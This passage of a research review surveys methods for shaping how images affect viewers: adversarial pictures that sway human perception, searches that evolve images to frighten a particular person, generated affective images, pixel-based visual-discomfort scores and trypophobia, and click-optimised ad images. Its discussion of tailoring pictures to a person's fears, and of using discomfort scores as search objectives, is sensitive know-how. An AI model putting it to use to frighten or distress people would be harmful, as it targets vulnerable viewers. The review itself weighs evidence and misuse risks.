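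*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) challenged that assumption. The researchers altered photographs to fool ten networks at once, and gave each network an extra layer that imitates the blurring of human peripheral vision. They then showed the altered photographs to 38 people, displaying each image for about 65 milliseconds and following it with flickering noise. In one condition, participants had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" or "dog" for an altered photograph of an aeroplane. They chose the category targeted by the alteration more often than chance would predict.

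When a correct answer was available, the alterations also caused more mistakes than the same alterations turned upside down, so lower image quality alone did not explain the effect. But with unlimited time, people generally still saw the original object.

Later researchers disagreed about how much people and networks have in common. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could reliably predict how machines would label many kinds of adversarial image. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* replied that the agreement was weak and varied greatly from person to person and image to image. Much of it seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour, and it fell almost to chance when the researchers controlled the choice of images and answers. The two findings are partly compatible, since a person can guess a machine's label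 without seeing the object themselves.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit. In three experiments with almost 400 people each, participants saw two nearly identical versions of a photograph and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. In one experiment, the researchers used photographs of things unrelated to the categories, such as an omelette, and altered each version towards a different category. People's choices between the same two versions shifted when the question changed, so they were not just picking the more distorted one.

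Even the smallest alteration, at most 2 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, had a reliable but tiny effect. In the experiment with two competing categories, people chose in the predicted direction on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network that was not used to make the images. Participants also had to choose between two pictures that differed in almost no other way. When asked directly what a single altered picture showed, they made few mistakes.

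Robust networks, which are trained on altered images to resist small changes, can produce much larger effects. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, viewers saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal. When a robust network guided alterations towards a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Alterations of the same size from an ordinary network had no such effect. The robust network's alterations were far larger than Veerabadran and colleagues' smallest ones, and they probably worked by adding recognisable features of the new animal.

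Robust networks still differ from people in how they respond to images. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) found that people could easily recognise the images that most excite a robust network's output units. The researchers also looked for large changes to an image that left a unit's response the same, but these results held only partly for people and other networks. A robust network may therefore be a better guide to what an object looks like than to how far a picture can change before people see something else.

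Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) ran a harsher test in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They searched BigGAN for pictures that two robust networks classified confidently but differently, for example as a lion and a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each of the 1,008 pictures. Each of the four networks tested matched people's choices on only 49% to 51% of trials, whereas the majority choice among the other viewers matched them on 85% to 87%.

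The four figures have to average about 50%, since whenever one network in a pair agrees with a person, the other must disagree. But one good network could have scored far above the rest. Reznik and colleagues simulated that case and got agreement of 86% to 88%. None of the four actual networks stood out, which means the search had found errors in all of them.

Seventeen networks that were not used in the search did better, agreeing with individual people on 67% of trials on average, though two people agreed with each other on 81%. Checking search results with a separate model therefore catches many errors, but the model still agrees with people substantially less often than another person would. Choosing a more robust model would not clearly help, because the more robust networks among the seventeen did not agree with people more often.

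Reznik and colleagues deliberately searched for disagreement, but a search for a strong response does not have to fail as badly. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) optimised pixels directly, without a generator. To avoid meaningless noise, they randomly varied the image during the search, which favours features that survive such changes. The resulting images contained recognisable parts of faces, bodies and scenes.

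Shinkle and Lescroart made one group of images from the average predictions for four people and showed them to four others. In the face area, the body area and an early visual area called V3, images optimised for the region drew a significantly stronger response than images optimised for other regions. This shows that the images targeted the intended region in new people's brains. The researchers did not compare the images with photographs, so the result does not show that the responses were unusually strong.

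Images seem most likely to affect people as intended when the search relies on features that many models share. Elsayed and colleagues optimised images against ten networks at once, and both fMRI studies that tested new viewers with images designed to activate visual regions averaged predictions over several people. Averaging tends to cancel the errors of any one model, but it cannot remove errors that all the models make.

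Most of this evidence concerns which object people see, and an emotional reaction may not transfer in the same way. Elsayed et al. and Veerabadran et al. both suggested that someone could alter a politician's photograph to make the politician look more or less trustworthy, but neither group tested this.

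## Images evolved to frighten the person watching

Valevicius and colleagues ran a closed loop steered by the viewer's own fear ratings, so they did not need a model to predict emotional reactions. *MindPilot*'s emotion task similarly used ratings to steer towards pleasant pictures.

### The experiment

Twenty people viewed generated pictures and rated their fear on a continuous ten-point scale while a wearable sensor recorded their skin conductance. Each evolutionary search lasted ten generations of eight pictures, or 80 in all.

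The researchers compared three kinds of score: the viewer's fear rating, the viewer's skin conductance response and, as a control, a random number.

In the last three generations, the pictures selected by fear ratings scored 1.67 points higher for fear than those selected at random and 1.72 points higher than those selected by skin conductance. The skin conductance pictures therefore scored 0.05 points lower than the random ones, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.94).

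The full article appeared in *Psychiatry and Clinical Neurosciences* in 2026. Skoltech, a Moscow research institute, had joined the project by then. Its *Researchers developed a neural network-based approach for analyzing scary personal experiences* (2026) describes the same number of participants and the same pattern. Fear rose when ratings guided the search, but when the bodily signal guided it, the pictures were on average no scarier than the reference images.

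Participants gave new ratings in every generation, so the gain cannot come from selecting pictures that happened to score well once. But they may have noticed that their ratings affected which pictures they saw next. Someone who sees more and more insects after rating insects as frightening can guess the experiment's purpose and may rate accordingly. The random condition does not rule this out.

### Why the search needed a smaller space

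The generator's latent vectors contain 768 numbers. When Valevicius and colleagues let the search vary all of them, it did not settle on any frightening category. They do not explain why, but the search probably had too few ratings. A search of 80 pictures gives only about one score for every ten numbers, and most random changes to the numbers probably don't affect how frightening a picture is. The monkey experiments varied 4,096 numbers, but they could use up to 10,000 images. A person rating ten pictures a minute would need nearly 17 hours to rate that many.

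The researchers therefore narrowed the search. They applied principal components analysis, which finds and ranks the directions in which data varies most, to the latent vectors of 2,700 animal pictures, and kept the first 80 directions. The search moved only along these, and the program converted each result back into 768 numbers for the generator. The search now settled on a category within about six generations, or 48 pictures.

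This probably helped because there were far fewer directions to try, and because a step in any of them tended to turn one kind of animal into another, so viewers could easily rate the two differently.

The drawback was that the search could find only animals. It could not find a sheer drop, a gunman, an injury, or a pattern that is uncomfortable to look at without depicting anything. The experiment therefore shows that a search guided by ratings can find the animals a viewer fears, but does not show that it can find the most frightening picture the generator can make. The researchers also made the search considerably easier by choosing a subject in which fear varies so much.

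### Arousing insects that did not frighten

The searches guided by fear ratings and those guided by skin conductance both mostly ended on insects, while the random condition tended towards mammals. Valevicius and colleagues conclude that fear and bodily arousal do not always occur together, since the skin conductance search found the right kind of animal but its pictures lacked whatever would have made them consciously frightening.

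There is weak evidence against a simpler explanation, that skin conductance was too noisy to steer the search. Pure noise should have produced roughly the same result as random scores, but the random searches did not end on insects, so some information apparently got through. The evidence is weak because the 2024 paper describes where the pictures ended up without testing the difference between insects and mammals statistically.

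Arousal may also have come from a feeling other than fear. Skin conductance can rise with disgust, surprise or interest, and insects could plausibly provoke all three. Participants rated only their fear, so the experiment cannot distinguish between these feelings.

Other work also suggests that the relationship depends on the subject of the picture. *Subjective and psychophysiological response to pictures of ancestral and modern threats* compared fear ratings with bodily reactions to four kinds of threat. For pictures of heights, firearms and airborne disease, a bodily reaction was more likely when rated fear was higher. Venomous snakes received the highest fear ratings, but those ratings did not detectably predict a reaction. Rated fear and type of threat together explained only about 7% of the variation in reactions.

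Brain and eye measurements have similar problems. Gilbert, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Responses to Naturalistic and AI-generated Affective Pictures*, recorded EEG and pupil size while people viewed pleasant, neutral and unpleasant pictures. One EEG signal they used, the late positive potential, is larger for both pleasant and unpleasant pictures than for neutral ones. A search that tried to maximise it could therefore end with a pleasant picture, such as a romantic couple or a victorious athlete. Pupil size showed the expected differences in the second round of the study but not in the first, when a black background made pupils react strongly to the light of each picture.

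For a search aimed at fear, the viewer's rating is a better objective than a bodily signal, which is harder to fake but measures something other than fear.

Valevicius and colleagues next plan to replace the rating with a prediction of fear from brain activity, and to compare predictions from different brain regions. If a region contributes to felt fear, pictures that maximise its prediction should frighten people. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* ran a related evolutionary search on encoding models of the amygdala and its subregions. Any such search would still need people's ratings as a check, because *NeuroVolve* produced smiling faces.

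### Frightening pictures made from prompts

Image generators can produce frightening pictures without a search. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Generate Affective Images*, Behnke, Kłoskowski and colleagues (2026) built a library of 847 generated images for 12 categories of feeling, including fear and a neutral state. For many of the images, they had a language model describe photographs that had evoked strong reactions in earlier research, then gave each description to an image generator. Across six studies, 2,470 people from 58 countries rated images on scales from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely).

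In the first study, 589 people rated generated images and images from existing databases. Participants also compared matched pairs directly. From the pairs that people judged to differ slightly, Behnke and colleagues estimated the smallest difference in rating that corresponds to a difference people notice. The results for the four negative emotions were as follows:

| Emotion | Generated images | Database images | Smallest noticeable difference |
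|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 4.76 | 4.66 | 0.33 |
| Anger | 4.80 | 5.06 | 0.41 |
| Disgust | 5.10 | 5.39 | 0.45 |
| Sadness | 4.96 | 5.17 | 0.33 |

The generated images were as effective as the database images at evoking fear and slightly less effective for the other three emotions, but all four gaps were smaller than people would typically notice. Behnke and colleagues attribute the lower effectiveness mainly to the generators' filters. In their early attempts, the filters blocked even moderate scenes such as a street fight.

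The smallest difference in fear that people notice, 0.33 points, is about 5% of a seven-point scale. In the search experiment, fear rose by 1.67 points, or about 17% of a ten-point scale, so the search seems to have increased fear by about three times the smallest noticeable amount. This comparison is rough because the scales and participants differed.

Gilbert and colleagues found a less favourable result for generated pictures. Their 109 participants reacted to both generated and original pictures in the expected way, but less strongly to the generated ones. They used older generators than most of those used to make the library, which may explain part of the difference in results from the library.

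A prompt can also draw on a person's own worries. In *Pilot study of an anxiety induction method applying generative artificial intelligence* (2026), 34 healthy adults wore a headset that displayed generated pictures of their worries around the room, as a "worry gallery". They reported more anxiety after these pictures than after neutral ones. The effect was medium-sized, and larger when the pictures seemed realistic and matched the worry well. Heart rate and skin conductance did not rise significantly, so participants reported anxiety without a clear bodily response, the reverse of the result with the insects.

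The pilot used neutral pictures for comparison, so it does not show how much the personal content contributed. Generic frightening pictures, or asking people to imagine their worries, might have worked as well.

### Whether generators drift towards fear

Some researchers suspect that generators produce fearful pictures even when nobody asks for them. In *Generating Fearful Images*, Mehta and Buntain (2024) examined 10,000 prompts that people had given to Stable Diffusion, along with the resulting images. They used one model to label the emotions in each prompt and another to label the emotion in each image.

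When a prompt expressed fear, the image did too about 60% of the time. Every other emotion carried over less than half the time. Fear also had the highest false-positive rate. As the paper defines that rate, the image model detected fear in nearly 40% of the images whose prompts did not express it.

The results section describes the same figure differently, as the share of fearful images that came from prompts without fear. If 10 prompts in 100 expressed fear, the two rates above would give 6 fearful images from those prompts and about 36 from the other 90, so 86% of the fearful images would come from prompts without fear. The bias would be much more visible to users than the 40% figure suggests.

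Mehta and Buntain found the same ranking in two newer generators, Stable Diffusion XL and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5, using 1,642 of the prompts. They hypothesize that fearful content is overrepresented in training data because it attracts attention online, but the study did not examine the training data. In Maryland Today's *How Images Reflect AI's Dark 'Spiral'*, Buntain suggests giving users a slider for emotional tone.

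The larger weakness is that no viewers rated how the images made them feel. The image model had to assign one emotion to every picture, because its training data had no neutral category, so it could label a dull or ambiguous picture as fearful. It also learned mainly from web images and may misread the dark, stylised artwork that generators often produce. When the researchers checked the model, they accepted 86% of a sample of 200 labels, and it labelled random noise mostly as joy rather than fear. But on a separate set of photographs rated by people, fear was again among the emotions with the highest false-positive rates, though all were below 20%. Some of the apparent drift may therefore come from the labelling.

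In *Psyche and pixels*, 239 participants rated generated images of psychiatric illness and institutions as more negative and more arousing than images of other medical scenes. Generators evidently give some subjects a darker tone than others, but this could reflect stereotypes about mental illness and does not show that generators tend towards frightening images in general.

### What a search adds to a good prompt

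None of these studies compares a search with a prompt. Valevicius and colleagues compared their search with random scores, which are easy to beat. In a harder test, the same people would also rate pictures made from a plain request for a frightening insect. Most of the searches guided by fear ended on insects, so such a request might have produced much of the gain without any ratings to guide it.

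Prompting and searching also overlap. Behnke and colleagues revised many of their pictures, discussed how well each matched its intended emotion and chose 20 per category for testing, which amounts to a slow search with the researchers as scorers. Even so, only 64% of the 847 images received their highest average rating for the intended emotion, so people's reactions are hard to predict from a description alone.

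A search could be more useful when someone doesn't know exactly what frightens them about spiders, or finds it hard to say. Gurgen Soghoyan, a co-author of the 2026 article, told Skoltech that the team had successfully implemented a personalised approach. Each viewer's ratings did steer that viewer's pictures, but the 2024 paper does not report whether people found their own pictures more frightening than pictures evolved for someone else. Gu and colleagues ran that kind of test with brain responses.

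Coarser tailoring has had little effect. When Behnke and colleagues adapted pictures to the viewer's cultural region, fear ratings rose by 0.17 points, about half the smallest noticeable difference. So far there is no good evidence that images found by search frighten people more than images made from a well-written prompt.

### Training a generator on estimated emotion

Collecting ratings from viewers is slow, so Shu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *EmoFeedback²*, trained a model to estimate them. They started with a large model that can analyse pictures and trained it on 14,563 images that people had rated for valence and arousal from 1 to 9. They then used its estimates in two ways:

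1. During training, the generator made eight images for each prompt. The model estimated the emotion in each one, and training pushed the generator towards producing images like those closest to the requested values.
2. When someone later used the generator, the model compared the best and worst of a new set of eight images and rewrote the prompt. This happened three times.

Images score higher the closer they are to a requested emotion, such as a valence of 2 and an arousal of 8, so overshooting the target does not raise the score. This removes one cause of over-optimisation, although the generator could still learn to exploit errors in the model's estimates.

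Shu and colleagues tested for this with a separate model and with people. On their own test set, the average error measured with the separate model was 0.51 for valence and 0.77 for arousal, compared with 0.98 and 1.13 for Qwen-Image, the most accurate of the other generators they compared. Twenty people then rated 500 images without knowing the requested values. Based on their ratings, the errors were 0.62 for valence and 0.72 for arousal, compared with 0.93 and 0.90 for Qwen-Image.

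People's ratings therefore confirmed that the method works, but they showed the error in arousal falling by only 0.18 points, about half the drop measured with the separate model. In another test, the researchers requested low, medium and high values for the same prompt. People's average ratings moved in the requested direction in 87% of steps for valence and 84% for arousal, compared with at most 71% and 67% for the other generators.

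These results concern the emotion people perceived in a picture, which can differ from what they felt. A photograph of a terrified face conveys fear but may not frighten anyone. Low valence and high arousal describe anger and disgust as well as fear. *EmoFeedback²* therefore shows that a generator can learn to express a requested emotional tone, but not that it can frighten people to a requested degree.

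### Graded exposure and its misuse

The stated purpose of the fear research is to help people with phobias. *SpiderNets* (2025), which develops vision models that predict how much fear a picture will cause, calls exposure therapy the gold standard for treating phobias. The therapist and patient work through a fear hierarchy, a personal list of situations ranked from easiest to hardest. The therapist adjusts the intensity according to the distress the patient reports and whether the patient approaches or avoids the feared thing. In Skoltech's example, someone afraid of spiders starts with cartoons, continues with photographs and videos, and eventually learns to relax near a live spider.

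Generated pictures could fill gaps in such a hierarchy. But a therapist needs a picture of a particular intensity, whereas the published search looked for ever more frightening ones. Requesting a target level, as *EmoFeedback²* does, would suit therapy better if the level were based on the patient's own fear.

Soghoyan told Skoltech that the algorithm escalates fear by learning from both skin conductance and reported fear. The experiment supports this only for reported fear, so a therapist who relied on skin conductance alone could misjudge how frightened a patient was. The work has not yet shown any therapeutic benefit. The 2024 paper describes an experiment on evoking fear that included no treatment, and the worry gallery has so far involved only healthy adults.

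The same technique could be used to torment someone. Doing this secretly with the published method would be difficult, because the search depends on honest ratings from the victim, who could stop looking. Skin conductance would not have been an adequate substitute for the ratings in this experiment. Models that predict fear from a picture are more worrying, because they can score images without anyone watching.

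For now, a much simpler form of misuse is more likely, in which someone who knows about a person's phobia asks a generator for pictures of the feared thing and sends them to that person. A search adds another risk because its results record what frightens a particular person. A clinic that used the method would need to protect those results like other medical information.

The experiments provide little evidence about lasting harm. Participants in the library studies gave written consent, were told beforehand that the images might provoke strong reactions, and could pause if they felt uncomfortable. They saw each image at full size for four seconds, then a smaller version while they rated it. Gilbert and colleagues also warned their participants about disturbing content and showed each picture for one or two seconds. *Beyond traditional stimuli*, which tested generated images as a way to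 evoke negative emotions, notes that such tasks often show pictures for only a few seconds.

The reported results cover feelings and bodily reactions around the time of viewing. They do not show whether anyone later had nightmares, unwanted memories of the pictures or a stronger phobia. Warnings are ethically necessary, but they may lead the most vulnerable people to decline to take part, which would make the average reaction milder than it would be among people who came across the same pictures unprepared.

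The search experiment was also too small to detect rare harm. Even if none of the 20 participants had suffered lasting distress, the true rate could be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. The safety record of exposure therapy does not show that the search is safe either, because a therapist can stay at one level until the patient's fear subsides, whereas the search moved on to new pictures after every eight ratings.

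## Stripes, clusters of holes and other patterns that are uncomfortable to look at

Some pictures are uncomfortable to look at whatever they show, whereas the searches for frightening pictures depended on the subject, usually an insect. A computer can partly predict this discomfort from the pixels alone. *A Cerebral Basis for Visual Discomfort and Visual Stress* (Hibbard, Allen and colleagues, 2026) defines visual discomfort as an uncomfortable experience in response to something seen. Stripes are the best-known cause of this discomfort, which can involve eye strain, headache, nausea, an urge to look away, or illusions of colour, shape and movement.

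A striped rug can strain someone's eyes or give them a headache without frightening them. This discomfort is different from fear of what a picture shows, such as a spider.

### How natural scenes spread contrast

A picture is made up of wave patterns. Coarse waves carry broad areas such as sky and ground, and fine waves carry texture. In natural scenes, the strength of the waves falls roughly as 1/*f*, where *f* is spatial frequency (the number of light-dark cycles in a given distance), so waves twice as fine are about half as strong. *What causes trypophobia?* (Cole, Bansal and Eacott, 2026) explains that without this decline, neighbouring blades of grass might differ more in brightness than the lawn differs from the sky.

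According to the theory of efficient coding, the visual system has adapted to this spread and can represent a natural scene with only a few neurons firing strongly. A picture with too much contrast in medium-sized detail, to which human vision is most sensitive, may make many more neurons fire, which uses more oxygen. The discomfort could be a signal to look away.

The evidence from brain scans is mixed. Hibbard and colleagues describe a study in which photographs of buildings with a more natural spread were more comfortable to look at and produced a smaller blood-oxygen response. But some fMRI studies found the strongest responses to images with a natural spread. These studies mostly measured how steeply contrast falls as detail gets finer. That measure may be too crude, because two pictures can have the same overall slope and still differ greatly at particular scales and orientations.

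### A score computed from the pixels

Penacchio and Wilkins (2015), in *Visual discomfort and the spatial distribution of Fourier energy*, turned the idea into a score. Their program measures the strength of the waves at every scale and orientation, and compares the result with a cone-shaped surface that represents the 1/*f* pattern. It raises or lowers the cone to get the best fit, but keeps its shape fixed. The score is the sum of the squared remaining differences.

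Penacchio and Wilkins tested the score on 765 images in seven sets: two of abstract art, two of building fronts, one of rural and urban scenes, one of animals, and one of randomly arranged discs. In most of the sets, at least ten student volunteers rated each image. The score explained an average of 18% of the variance in discomfort ratings. This rose to 27% when Penacchio and Wilkins gave more weight to the scales at which human vision is most sensitive. Hibbard and colleagues say that departures from 1/*f* can predict nearly half the variance, but the 2015 average is a safer guide because it covers such varied pictures.

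No score can match ratings perfectly when the raters disagree. For four of the sets, Penacchio and Wilkins repeatedly split the raters into two halves and compared their average ratings. The halves correlated with each other at 0.45 to 0.81, and the score correlated with one half's averages at 0.50 to 0.68. Penacchio and Wilkins conclude that the score explained most of the variance that it could. But the variance it explained, divided by the agreement between the halves, is about 66% and 57% for two of the sets and only 43% and 37% for the other two, so the conclusion holds only for the first two.

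The score was also high for designs that had caused complaints. A hospital consultant with migraine could not walk past new murals without risking a headache, and the hospital had to cover them. A photograph of one wall scored at the 95th percentile of the image collection. A Spanish town painted its streets with swirling white stripes, which led to complaints of seizures. Photographs of the streets averaged the 96th percentile. A rug that a newspaper said would "make you sick" scored at the 99th.

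These cases show that the score can be used to identify some troublesome designs, but they don't establish its false-positive rate, because Penacchio and Wilkins did not count the designs that score just as high and bother nobody.

### A model of the visual cortex

In *A mechanistic account of visual discomfort*, Penacchio, Otazu and colleagues (2023) used a computer model of the early visual cortex to try to explain why such pictures are uncomfortable. Some of the model's units excite their neighbours and others inhibit them. Each unit responds to edges at one of four orientations and one of 12 scales. The researchers took the model's settings from earlier work instead of fitting them to the ratings.

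The researchers measured three properties of the model's response to each image: the total activity, how concentrated it was in a few units, and how evenly it was spread across orientations. The people who rated the building fronts were told to judge discomfort, not ugliness or dislike.

| Image set | Images | Raters | Correlation of discomfort with total activity | Variance explained by the three properties together |
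|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building fronts, set 1 | 74 | 10 | 0.57 | 40% |
| Building fronts, set 2 | 74 | 10 | 0.65 | 45% |
| Abstract art, set 1 | 50 | 53 | 0.38 | 15% |
| Abstract art, set 2 | 50 | 79 | 0.31 | 27% |

For the art, the last column uses only the units tuned to the finest detail, because combining the three properties across the whole model did not improve the prediction. Penacchio and colleagues also fitted the combinations to the same ratings they were meant to explain, so the model would probably be less accurate on new pictures.

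People rated the art online, on screens of unknown size and at unknown distances, which may partly explain the weaker results. The model also does not include colour. Hibbard and colleagues report that discomfort increases with the colour difference between neighbouring surfaces, so the model would not account for part of what makes a generator's colour pictures uncomfortable.

Building fronts were more uncomfortable when the model's activity was concentrated in one orientation, as it is for stripes. In the second art set, images were more uncomfortable when the activity was less concentrated. *Differential Effects of Orientation and Spatial-Frequency Spectra on Visual Unpleasantness* likewise found that artificial images were most unpleasant when their contrast was spread evenly across orientations. Unpleasantness may not be exactly the same as discomfort, but a score that rises when one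 orientation dominates would probably misjudge some kinds of picture.

O'Hare and Hibbard (2024), in *Support for the efficient coding account of visual discomfort*, recorded EEG from 11 people as they viewed 48 artworks, natural scenes and artificial patterns. The response of a simpler cortex model predicted their discomfort ratings, as did the predictability of the edges in each image. The EEG response depended more on contrast, so a search that used EEG as a proxy for discomfort might end with high-contrast pictures that are not especially uncomfortable.

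### Differences between viewers

Some people immediately look away from a striped pattern that others view without discomfort. According to Hibbard and colleagues, stripes cause more discomfort in young people, people with migraine or frequent headaches, and neurodivergent people. The paper *Pattern glare* links the greater sensitivity of people with migraine to an over-excitable visual cortex.

Penacchio and colleagues simulated this by weakening inhibition in their model. Its response to ordinary pictures became more like its normal response to uncomfortable ones, and more pictures produced a response above the level associated with high discomfort. Weaker inhibition could therefore explain the differences between people, but the simulation doesn't establish that it does. Hibbard and colleagues cite a study that found mixed evidence for a link between discomfort and the brain chemicals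 that control excitation and inhibition.

They also describe a comparison of 11 diagnoses and forms of neurodiversity, including autism, migraine and anxiety. The same kinds of sights bothered people in every group, and the groups differed mainly in how strongly they reacted. If that holds for individual pictures, a screening tool could rank them the same way for sensitive viewers and apply a stricter threshold. The average rating from ten students is a poor basis for that threshold because it could easily hide a strong reaction like the hospital consultant's.

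### Trypophobia

Trypophobia is an aversion to clusters of small holes or bumps, such as those in a lotus seed head or aerated chocolate. People who have it report nausea, itching or a feeling that their skin is crawling. Cole and colleagues estimate that it affects 10% to 18% of adults. In the largest study described in *Is trypophobia real?*, 9.7% of 2,558 people in the UK reached the threshold on a standard questionnaire.

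Cole and Wilkins (2013) gave the condition its first scientific description in *Fear of Holes*. They found that pictures that provoke it have unusually high contrast in medium-sized detail, as do a range of dangerous animals. They proposed that people react to the resemblance without being aware of it.

Cole and colleagues compare four explanations:

- The contrast in the pictures over-excites the visual cortex.
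- The clusters resemble the markings of dangerous animals.
- They resemble skin disease or parasites.
- People learn the aversion from others, particularly online.

Social learning is unlikely to fully explain the discomfort people feel at clusters of holes, since *Preschool children aged 4 to 5 years show discomfort with trypophobic images* found it in children who had probably never read about it.

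Experiments that alter the pictures only weakly support the first explanation. *Trypophobic Discomfort is Spatial-Frequency Dependent* (2017) found no change in discomfort when the medium-sized detail was removed, but it tested only 15 people. *Object Clusters or Spectral Energy?* had 147 people rate 31 pictures in several versions. In some versions, the researchers gave the contrast a natural spread. In others, they scrambled the positions of the waves, which makes the holes disappear but preserves the amount of contrast at each scale. Scrambling accounted for 25% of the variation in comfort, and changing the contrast accounted for 9%. When the holes remained visible, changing the contrast made no detectable difference.

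Cole and colleagues point out that scrambling removes every recognisable feature and leaves something like patchy cloud. The experiment therefore shows that people have to see the holes to feel uncomfortable, but it doesn't explain why holes bother them.

DiMattina, Pipitone and colleagues (2024), in *Trypophobia, skin disease, and the visual discomfort of natural textures*, asked 284 students to rate 70 grey images: 56 ordinary textures, five trypophobic pictures of clustered holes and nine pictures of skin disease. Students with high and low trypophobia scores both found the skin disease pictures uncomfortable, but only those with high scores found the holes about as uncomfortable as the skin disease. Excess contrast in medium-sized detail did not significantly predict comfort, and the ordinary textures also had this excess.

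These results fit the disease explanation best, and Cole and colleagues also consider it the most likely. *Is trypophobia more related to disgust than to fear?* found that trypophobic pictures evoke more disgust than fear. *Priming with skin-problems increases fear of clusters* found that thinking about skin problems strengthens the reaction. Image statistics could still contribute, since an evolved aversion to disease must work through some brain mechanism. But a score based only on the spread of contrast will miss much of what makes these pictures uncomfortable to look at.

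### The score as a search objective

Penacchio and Wilkins's program takes a few milliseconds per image and works without a viewer, so a search could use its score as an objective. An explained variance of 27% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.52 with people's ratings, close to that of the invented proxy in the worked example. On the same assumptions, the highest-scoring of 80 images would on average be about as uncomfortable as the one a viewer would pick as the most uncomfortable of six. With the cortex model's better results on building fronts, the viewer would be picking from 11 images instead of six.

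There is also reason to expect over-optimisation. The score rises with departures from the natural spread of contrast, but Penacchio and colleagues note that the brain processes some unnatural images normally, including some with very little contrast. A search could therefore collect unusual but harmless images. The score also wouldn't guide the search towards clusters of holes on skin, which can be extremely unpleasant because of what they suggest.

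Someone who wanted an uncomfortable picture would hardly need to search an image generator for one. When Penacchio and Wilkins searched online for patterns that make people dizzy, the first 20 results averaged the 93rd percentile.

### The score as a filter

The same score could screen a generator's output. At a correlation of 0.52, flagging the highest-scoring 5% of images would catch only about a quarter of the most uncomfortable 5%, and about three-quarters of the flagged images would be false alarms. Flagging the top 20% would catch about 60%, but one image in five would then need checking. The score is therefore too inaccurate to block pictures automatically, though it could help a designer decide which ones to check with people. A stricter threshold to protect people with migraine would flag even more harmless pictures.

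One advantage of using a score as a filter rather than as a search objective is that ordinary pictures have not been selected to exploit its errors. This advantage would disappear if a developer trained a generator to get low scores. A detector kept out of the training would then help to find uncomfortable pictures that the score misses.

Clusters of holes need a separate detector. The neural networks in *Modelling response to trypophobia trigger using intermediate layers of ImageNet networks* (2020) recognised trypophobic pictures with more than 94% accuracy, and a much smaller network still reached 91%. If trypophobic pictures are rare, though, most of the pictures a detector flags could be harmless. In a batch of 10,000 pictures, 100 of them trypophobic, a detector that was right 94% of the time for both kinds would flag 94 trypophobic pictures and 594 harmless ones.

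No published study appears to have used a computed discomfort score to steer an image generator towards uncomfortable pictures. The closest work is *Visual Discomfort in the Built Environment* (Valentine, Wilkins and colleagues, 2025), which used the image generator Midjourney to make building fronts and then scored them with a tool based on the same kind of wave analysis. One of the paper's reviewers objected that it covered only nine designs and that nobody had rated them for discomfort.

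Another system, described in *Quality Assessment and Distortion-aware Saliency Prediction for AI-Generated Omnidirectional Images* (2025), selects images partly for predicted comfort. A generator makes two panoramic images for each prompt, and a trained model predicts how people would judge their quality, comfort and match to the prompt. The program then filters the images by the average of the three predictions. This is a very small search, and reversing the comfort score would turn it into a search for discomfort.

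## Advertising images trained on clicks and other searches for attention

Online shops already train image generators to get more clicks. The usual measure is the click-through rate, the share of showings that lead to a click. Much of the published work comes from researchers at JD.com, a Chinese online retailer.

### What counts as attention

The word "attention" can refer to gaze, clicks, viewing time or what people remember. Researchers test memory by asking people to spot repeated pictures.

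An image can raise one of these without raising another. A misleading thumbnail may attract clicks from people who leave two seconds later, and a shopper who needs a kettle may click on a dull picture of one and forget it at once.

Live tests on video and advertising platforms measure interactions and time spent separately. In *Action-Aware Generative Sequence Modeling for Short Video Recommendation* (2026), a new ranking model raised the rate of interactions such as likes by 2.1% but watch time by only 0.11%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System* (2025) describes a Pinterest advertising system with separate rewards for a click and a "click30", presumably a click after which the person stays for at least 30 seconds.

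### A system trained on real clicks

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Creatives with Clicks*, describe a system that edits existing advertisements to get more clicks. They trained it in four steps:

1. A vision model described 51 features of more than 550,000 advertising images, such as the layout, the background and the amount of text. Statistical tests and the researchers' judgement narrowed these to 28 features associated with the click rate.
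2. The researchers paired images of the same product that had clearly different click rates. A language model compared each pair and suggested changes to the less successful image. About 100,000 of these examples taught a smaller model, the prompt model, to write suggestions without seeing the better image.
3. The prompt model wrote several suggestions for each advertisement. An image editor carried them out, people checked the results, and the platform showed them to shoppers.
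4. For each original image, the researchers paired a suggestion that had led to more clicks with one that had led to fewer. They used 68,704 of these pairs to train the prompt model again.

The image editor stays fixed, and only the model that instructs it learns from clicks. The last step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the model more likely than a frozen copy of itself to write the winning suggestion and less likely to write the losing one. A model trained this way on limited data can learn irrelevant patterns, such as the order in which a suggestion lists its edits. The order does not affect the finished picture, so Zhang and colleagues penalised the model for treating reordered versions of the same suggestion differently.

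They tested the system for a week in 44 product categories, with about 20 million showings. They compared its suggestions with those of two general-purpose models and an earlier system by Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *CTR-Driven Advertising Image Generation with Multimodal Large Language Models*. The same image editor carried out all the suggestions. The table shows the relative change in click rate from the original advertisements.

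| Source of the suggestions | Change in click rate |
|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' system | +0.20% |
| Prompt model with ordinary DPO | +0.68% |
| GPT | +3.25% |
| Gemini | +5.52% |
| Prompt model with the added penalty | +6.86% |

Gemini achieved about 80% of the full system's gain without this training on the shop's clicks, so much of the improvement probably comes from tidying advertisements in ways that a general model can already suggest. Zhang and colleagues' examples have cleaner layouts, clearer products and more focused text.

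The extra 1.34 percentage points over Gemini are less certain, because the paper gives no margins of error. If the showings were split equally among the originals and the seven methods tested, and 1.5% of them led to a click, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.75 points. The actual standard error could well be larger, because the same 20 million showings also supplied training pairs. The comparison also leaves out the prompt model as it was before step 4, so it does not show how much the real clicks added.

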